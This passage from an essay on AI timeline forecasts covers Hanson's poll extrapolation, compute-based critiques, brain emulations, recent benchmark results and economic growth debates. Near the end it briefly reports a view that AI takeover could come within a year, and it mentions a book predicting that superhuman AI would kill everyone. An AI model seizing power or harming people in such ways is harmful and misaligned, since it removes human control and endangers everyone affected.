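Their opening example is a dollar invested at 10 percent a year, which takes about 241 years to grow to 10 billion dollars. An investor who measures progress in dollars will be 10 percent of the way there at one billion, after 217 years. Multiplying by ten gives a total of 2,174 years, nine times the actual figure, though only 24 years remain. An investor who measures progress by the logarithm of wealth will be 10 percent of the way there at ten dollars, after 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives the right total.

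In AI research, the growing resource is compute, the amount of calculation used to build or run a system. Xu and Shulman assume that compute gets ten times cheaper every 7.7 years and that spending on AI grows with world product, at 3.5 percent a year. Over twenty years, compute would become about 400 times cheaper and the budget would double, so researchers could use roughly a thousand times as much compute. Hanson's respondents reported 5 to 10 percent progress over about twenty years. Extrapolating at the same speed therefore assumes another thousandfold increase in compute for each further 5 or 10 percent.

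For 372 years, the same two trends give

10^(372/7.7) ≈ 10^48 times as much compute for the same money,

1.035^372 ≈ 10^5 times as much money,

and so about 10^53 times as much compute in all. Xu and Shulman took the largest training run of the time to be that of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It used about 10^23 arithmetic operations. Hanson's extrapolation would then put human-level AI at about 10^76 operations. Ordinary computers could not have done that much calculation with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. Xu and Shulman accept that the trends could not really continue so far. Their point is that evolution produced human intelligence with vastly less calculation, so an estimate that implies such a requirement must have gone wrong somewhere.

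They think the mistake is assuming a constant speed. They argue that researchers' sense of progress will rise faster as resources grow, with much of the rise coming in the last few multiplications of resources. They compare this to the evolution of intelligence. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99 percent of the time evolution took to produce humans, and after more than 90 percent of the growth in brain size. Yet few people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90 percent of the way to human level.

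The same calculation weakens the other estimates less. The 142-year estimate from the 2016 veterans implies about 10^43 operations. Xu and Shulman consider this extremely high but more arguable, because it is comparable to what they think evolution used. They also doubt the estimates of a few decades, because the compute used in the largest systems had been growing about tenfold a year in the years before 2016, and spending could not keep rising at that pace for thirty years.

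The argument shows that three claims cannot all be true: that the subfields had covered about 5 percent of the distance, that each further step will need as large a multiplication of compute as the last, and that human-level AI needs no more calculation than evolution did. The argument does not itself produce a date. If the second claim is false, Hanson's respondents could be right about the first, and human-level AI could still be much less than 372 years away.

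### Whether progress follows the calendar or the economy

Hanson's own writing on ems makes it hard for him to escape this conclusion by holding that progress simply takes time, however fast resources grow. To estimate how soon conventional AI would follow the first ems, he converted years into doublings of the economy. At today's pace, the economy would double about twenty times in three centuries. If ems arrived halfway to human-level AI, ten doublings would remain, and an em economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. This conversion assumes that sectors keep their present relative rates of innovation. Hanson therefore shares the assumption behind Xu and Shulman's calculation, that progress depends on how many times resources double.

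Hanson also expected computer hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades. If it does, compute will grow by far less than a factor of 10^53 over 372 years. But if each doubling of compute brings the same amount of progress, human-level AI will still require the same increase in compute, so it will take even longer to arrive.

A more promising reply is that compute may not have been the bottleneck. Even with unlimited computing power, researchers in 2012 might not have known what program to run, and the thousandfold growth would then explain little of the progress they reported. Surveys of researchers give this reply partial support. In 2016, AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that the cost of hardware had fallen fivefold over the past decade instead of twentyfold, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. The median answer was that AI would have made 50 percent less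 progress. Respondents gave the same figure for half as much progress in algorithms, and 30 percent for half as much researcher effort. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the figure rose to 60 percent for hardware and fell to 25 percent for researcher effort. Hardware again had the largest effect in 2023, but Grace and colleagues thought the effects of the other inputs were close enough to it to count against the idea that cheap computing is the dominant driver.

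The estimated losses from all five cuts in the 2016 survey add up to 210 percent. Respondents therefore cannot have been dividing past progress into separate shares, and they may have thought that progress needs several inputs at once. On that view, more compute would have been necessary but not sufficient, and Xu and Shulman need little more than this. The reply is also hard for Hanson to use, because he suggested in a blog post that algorithms may improve about as fast as hardware because better hardware lets researchers try out new algorithms.

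## Hanson's slow timeline and the evidence since

Hanson counts doublings of the economy instead of years, which lets him combine a slow research record with a sudden jump in growth. He connects the two through brain emulations, or "ems". Building an em would require detailed brain scans, good models of brain cells and a great deal of computing power, but not an understanding of how the brain as a whole produces intelligence. Ems might therefore arrive while ordinary AI research still had centuries to go at its present pace. They would speed up the economy, and research would speed up with it.

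### Emulations before other AI

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a short piece for the magazine Return, Hanson points out that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories could make everything that factories need, the economy could double every few months. But factories cannot make people, and a human population takes decades to double. Human-level AIs that cost no more to rent than human workers would remove this limit. An economy that doubled every three months would grow 60 times as fast as one that doubles every fifteen years. This estimate does not use the historical curves. It falls within the wide range that Hanson's sum of four exponentials gave, but it is several times slower than the CES version's two-week doublings.

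The argument applies to any human-level AI. Hanson thought ems "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to get there first.

Hanson's example of an em economy that finishes the remaining research in ten months assumes that today's economy doubles every fifteen years. In his Overcoming Bias post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson puts the average doubling time since 1980 at 24 years. At that rate, three centuries would contain 12.5 doublings instead of twenty. If the em economy doubled every month, about six months of research would remain if ems arrived halfway through the three centuries, and about ten months if they arrived after fifty years.

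In each case, ordinary human-level AI follows the first ems within a year. Its calendar date therefore depends almost entirely on when ems arrive, and hardly at all on the researchers' estimates, which seemed to put human-level AI centuries away. Neither of Hanson's two bodies of evidence is about brain scanning or cell models.

### At least a century, or about 2150

In the 2019 interview, Hanson nevertheless told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. If the average wait were two centuries and success were equally likely every year, the chance would be half a percent a year, or about 14 percent over thirty years. Hanson thought this too high because it treats human-level AI as a single discovery. If reaching it instead requires a great many small advances, the work would take roughly two centuries, give or take 10 percent, and researchers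 who were only halfway there would be very unlikely to finish in the next five years.

His evidence for small steps comes from other kinds of innovation. The most cited papers in a field account for a fairly small share of all its citations, and this pattern is the same across fields. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. Hanson conceded that AlphaGo was a bigger step than steady progress would produce, but thought computing had produced comparable steps over the previous seventy years.

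The Return piece is undated, but it treats GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as current news, which suggests 2021 or 2022. In it, Hanson put his median date at roughly 2150. He was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not arrive within thirty years, or before the early 2050s, and offered to bet on this. His median is more than two centuries earlier than the 2392 that AI Impacts extrapolated from his poll. The two dates do not conflict, because his median covers ems as well as other AI, but the poll can hardly be its main basis.

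Hanson based his slow timeline partly on his own experience. In 1983, as a physics student, he read about impressive AI demonstrations, thought human-level AI must be close, and left for Silicon Valley. He later concluded that such demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because any technology that takes several attempts will have only failures behind it until one succeeds.

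Hanson has since added another obstacle. He thinks that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and that falling fertility will soon shrink both. His Overcoming Bias post estimates how much innovation remains. Suppose that the economy doubles every *D* years until it peaks and then halves every *H* years. Its total output during the whole decline would equal what the old growth would have produced in another

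*T* = *D* log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

years. With *D* at 23.9, *H* at 60 and a peak thirty years away, this gives 30 + 43, or about 73 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. Other assumptions about fertility give 58 to 92 years. The typical answers in Hanson's poll implied another 180 to 380 years of research, so by these figures innovation would nearly stop long before AI reached human level. Hanson writes that beating this deadline will be "quite a challenge".

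In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on the same blog, his default forecast is a decline that starts in about forty years and lasts several centuries. He sees human-level AI before the decline starts as only an outside possibility. This is hard to reconcile with his older forecast of a much faster growth mode within a century.

Hanson's recent writing on AI is more about values than dates. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) responded to a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He objected that their reasoning would apply to any descendants who differed from people today, and he gave no date for AI. In September and October 2026, he wrote mainly about culture and morality. His latest post with AI in the title was *Don't Other AIs*, on September 25.

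### The dispute with Yudkowsky

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated AI on their shared blog in 2008, Yudkowsky objected that the transitions to farming and industry were a poor reference class for AI. Humans did the inventing before and after both transitions, with brains whose design hardly changed. An AI that could improve its own design would change the inventor, so he saw little reason to expect the old growth rates to apply. Hanson replied that every forecaster has to ignore most details. He preferred simplifications economists had already tested on past innovation to new ones devised for a case nobody had observed.

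In his 2019 account of the dispute, Hanson said that Yudkowsky expected the change to happen very fast and in one place, leaving no time to influence it once it had begun. Hanson gave this scenario some probability but thought Yudkowsky and others gave it too much. He said he would take it more seriously if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system, or evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

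Neither man's expectations fit later events very well. Several companies have advanced more or less together, through many successive models, which looks more like Hanson's small steps than a sudden leap by one project. But the steps have come much faster than he expected.

### Language, analogy and grasping

Claire Cardie's answer to Hanson's poll in 2013 implied that language processing would reach human level around 2093. Henry Kautz's answer in 2016 implied 2196. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by September 2026, AI scored 94 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with checkable answers.

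The evaluator METR measures how long a software task can be, in hours of expert human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the figure rose from 1.5 hours to just over three between April 20 and May 8, 2026, after METR added one new model. Neither test measures language as a whole, though a model needs to understand detailed instructions to do well on either. If language processing is now roughly at human level, the 80 percent that Cardie thought remained took only 13 years, so progress was about six times as fast as she had reported.

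Melanie Mitchell's 2012 estimate of 5 percent progress in analogical reasoning implied human-level ability in 2392. ARC-AGI-2 tests a closely related skill. The solver sees a few examples of one colored grid turning into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. In May 2025, François Chollet and colleagues reported a score of 3 percent for OpenAI's o3 model. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted results from ARC Prize, the test's organizer, showing a score of 95.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

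The newer ARC-AGI-3 puts the solver in unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve, without instructions. The same model scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Both tests require finding rules in small artificial worlds, while Mitchell's field also covers looser comparisons, such as noticing that a new legal case resembles an old one. The scores therefore do not prove that the field is finished, but its progress has clearly been faster than 5 percent every twenty years.

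The evidence from robotic grasping is more compatible with pessimistic estimates. Aaron Dollar's 2014 answer of under 1 percent implied almost two thousand more years. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. This proof of concept measured reliability at one kind of job in a place set up for it. It did not test other things a person can do, such as threading a needle or finding keys at the bottom of a bag.

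Hanson had warned that extrapolation fails when research conditions change, and the tools did change. The only sign of this in the poll was the recent acceleration that three of the last respondents mentioned, and the extrapolation did not account for it.

His view that intelligence consists of many specialized tools has also become harder to defend. He had expected that human-level AI would require separate advances in most subfields. Instead, the same general-purpose models improved at language, mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles at once. They may still contain many specialized parts, as Hanson thinks brains do, but researchers did not have to build those parts one subfield at a time.

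### AI's share of what the economy pays for

In the Return piece, Hanson proposed tracking how much the economy pays for different contributions. By far the most went to human workers. Much less went to machines, much less again to computers, and only a small fraction of the computer share to AI. He wrote that it would be time to worry about AI displacing people when AI's share became high. At the time, it was very low and rising very slowly.

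It is still very low. Todd puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of 100 billion dollars by July 2026. World product is more than 100 trillion dollars a year, so this is less than 0.1 percent of the total. Including other companies' AI revenue would raise the figure, and subtracting what AI companies pay for chips and electricity would lower it.

But the share is no longer rising slowly. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had expected the two companies to reach only 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026. US spending on compute also rose, from 37 billion dollars in 2023 to 90 billion in 2024 and 219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold each year, according to Import AI (2026). Much of that money is a bet on future revenue.

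The indicator may also give less warning than Hanson supposed. A share of 0.1 percent that doubled every year would reach 10 percent in under seven years, and it would stay below 1 percent for the first three.

### Forecasters since 2024

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public did so most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours.

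Todd also scored his own forecasts. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40 percent a year earlier. He thinks he guessed too low partly because progress sped up in 2024 and he only half expected the faster trend to last, and partly because he read benchmark scores linearly. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20. Xu and Shulman had made a similar objection to the extrapolation from Hanson's poll.

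Experts in current surveys still expect human-level AI to be decades away, though they expect it much sooner than Hanson does. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled experts about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. That implies roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, whereas Hanson was pretty sure that human-level AI would not arrive by then. Because the survey's definition leaves out physical work, this comparison somewhat overstates the disagreement.

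Some observers expect it much sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in November that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano saw a risk of AI takeover within a year. Mowshowitz also listed many skeptics. Opinion can also change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how its host recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but they started shortening again before he published it. Hanson's distrust of such dates still seems reasonable, though recent errors have mostly been in the opposite direction from the one he feared.

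### No jump in growth yet

World economic growth has shown no comparable change. Hanson gives a doubling time of 24 years for the period since 1980, or 2.9 percent growth a year, well below the 4.7 percent he started from in the 1990s. Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as most forecasters expected.

Rapid progress in AI may not change this soon. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10 percent in advanced economies "extremely unlikely" within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a better baseline, compared with about 2 percent now. They write that standard growth theory allows explosive growth, because automation can replace the labor that holds growth back. But that requires automation to spread quickly through the whole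 economy and people to keep spending most of their money on what it produces. Firms must also be willing to invest, the output must have buyers, AI must automate research itself, and AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy too much value.

The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Slow human tasks limit the gains from automating the others. Suppose that every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and that machines take over half of the work at no cost. If the workers move to the other half, output doubles once. Over fifteen years, that adds only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 10 percent a year over the same period would require machines to take over about three quarters of all work. Jones thinks growth could eventually pass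 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links, but he expects this to take decades.

Hanson's factory argument assumes these obstacles have been overcome and AIs can already do every job as cheaply as people. It could be right about what happens after that point even if Moll and Imas are right about the next 15 years. The economist Anton Korinek expects less delay than they do. In *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Cole (2026) reports Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years. Such automation would restore the loop from output to ideas that Davidson thinks broke around 1880.

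Moll has bet that US growth per head will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. Even if he wins, the result will be little evidence for or against Hanson's growth argument, because the earliest date in the CES version that hasn't already passed is 2067. By Hanson's arithmetic, the growth rate would also look almost normal until about a year before the change became noticeable.
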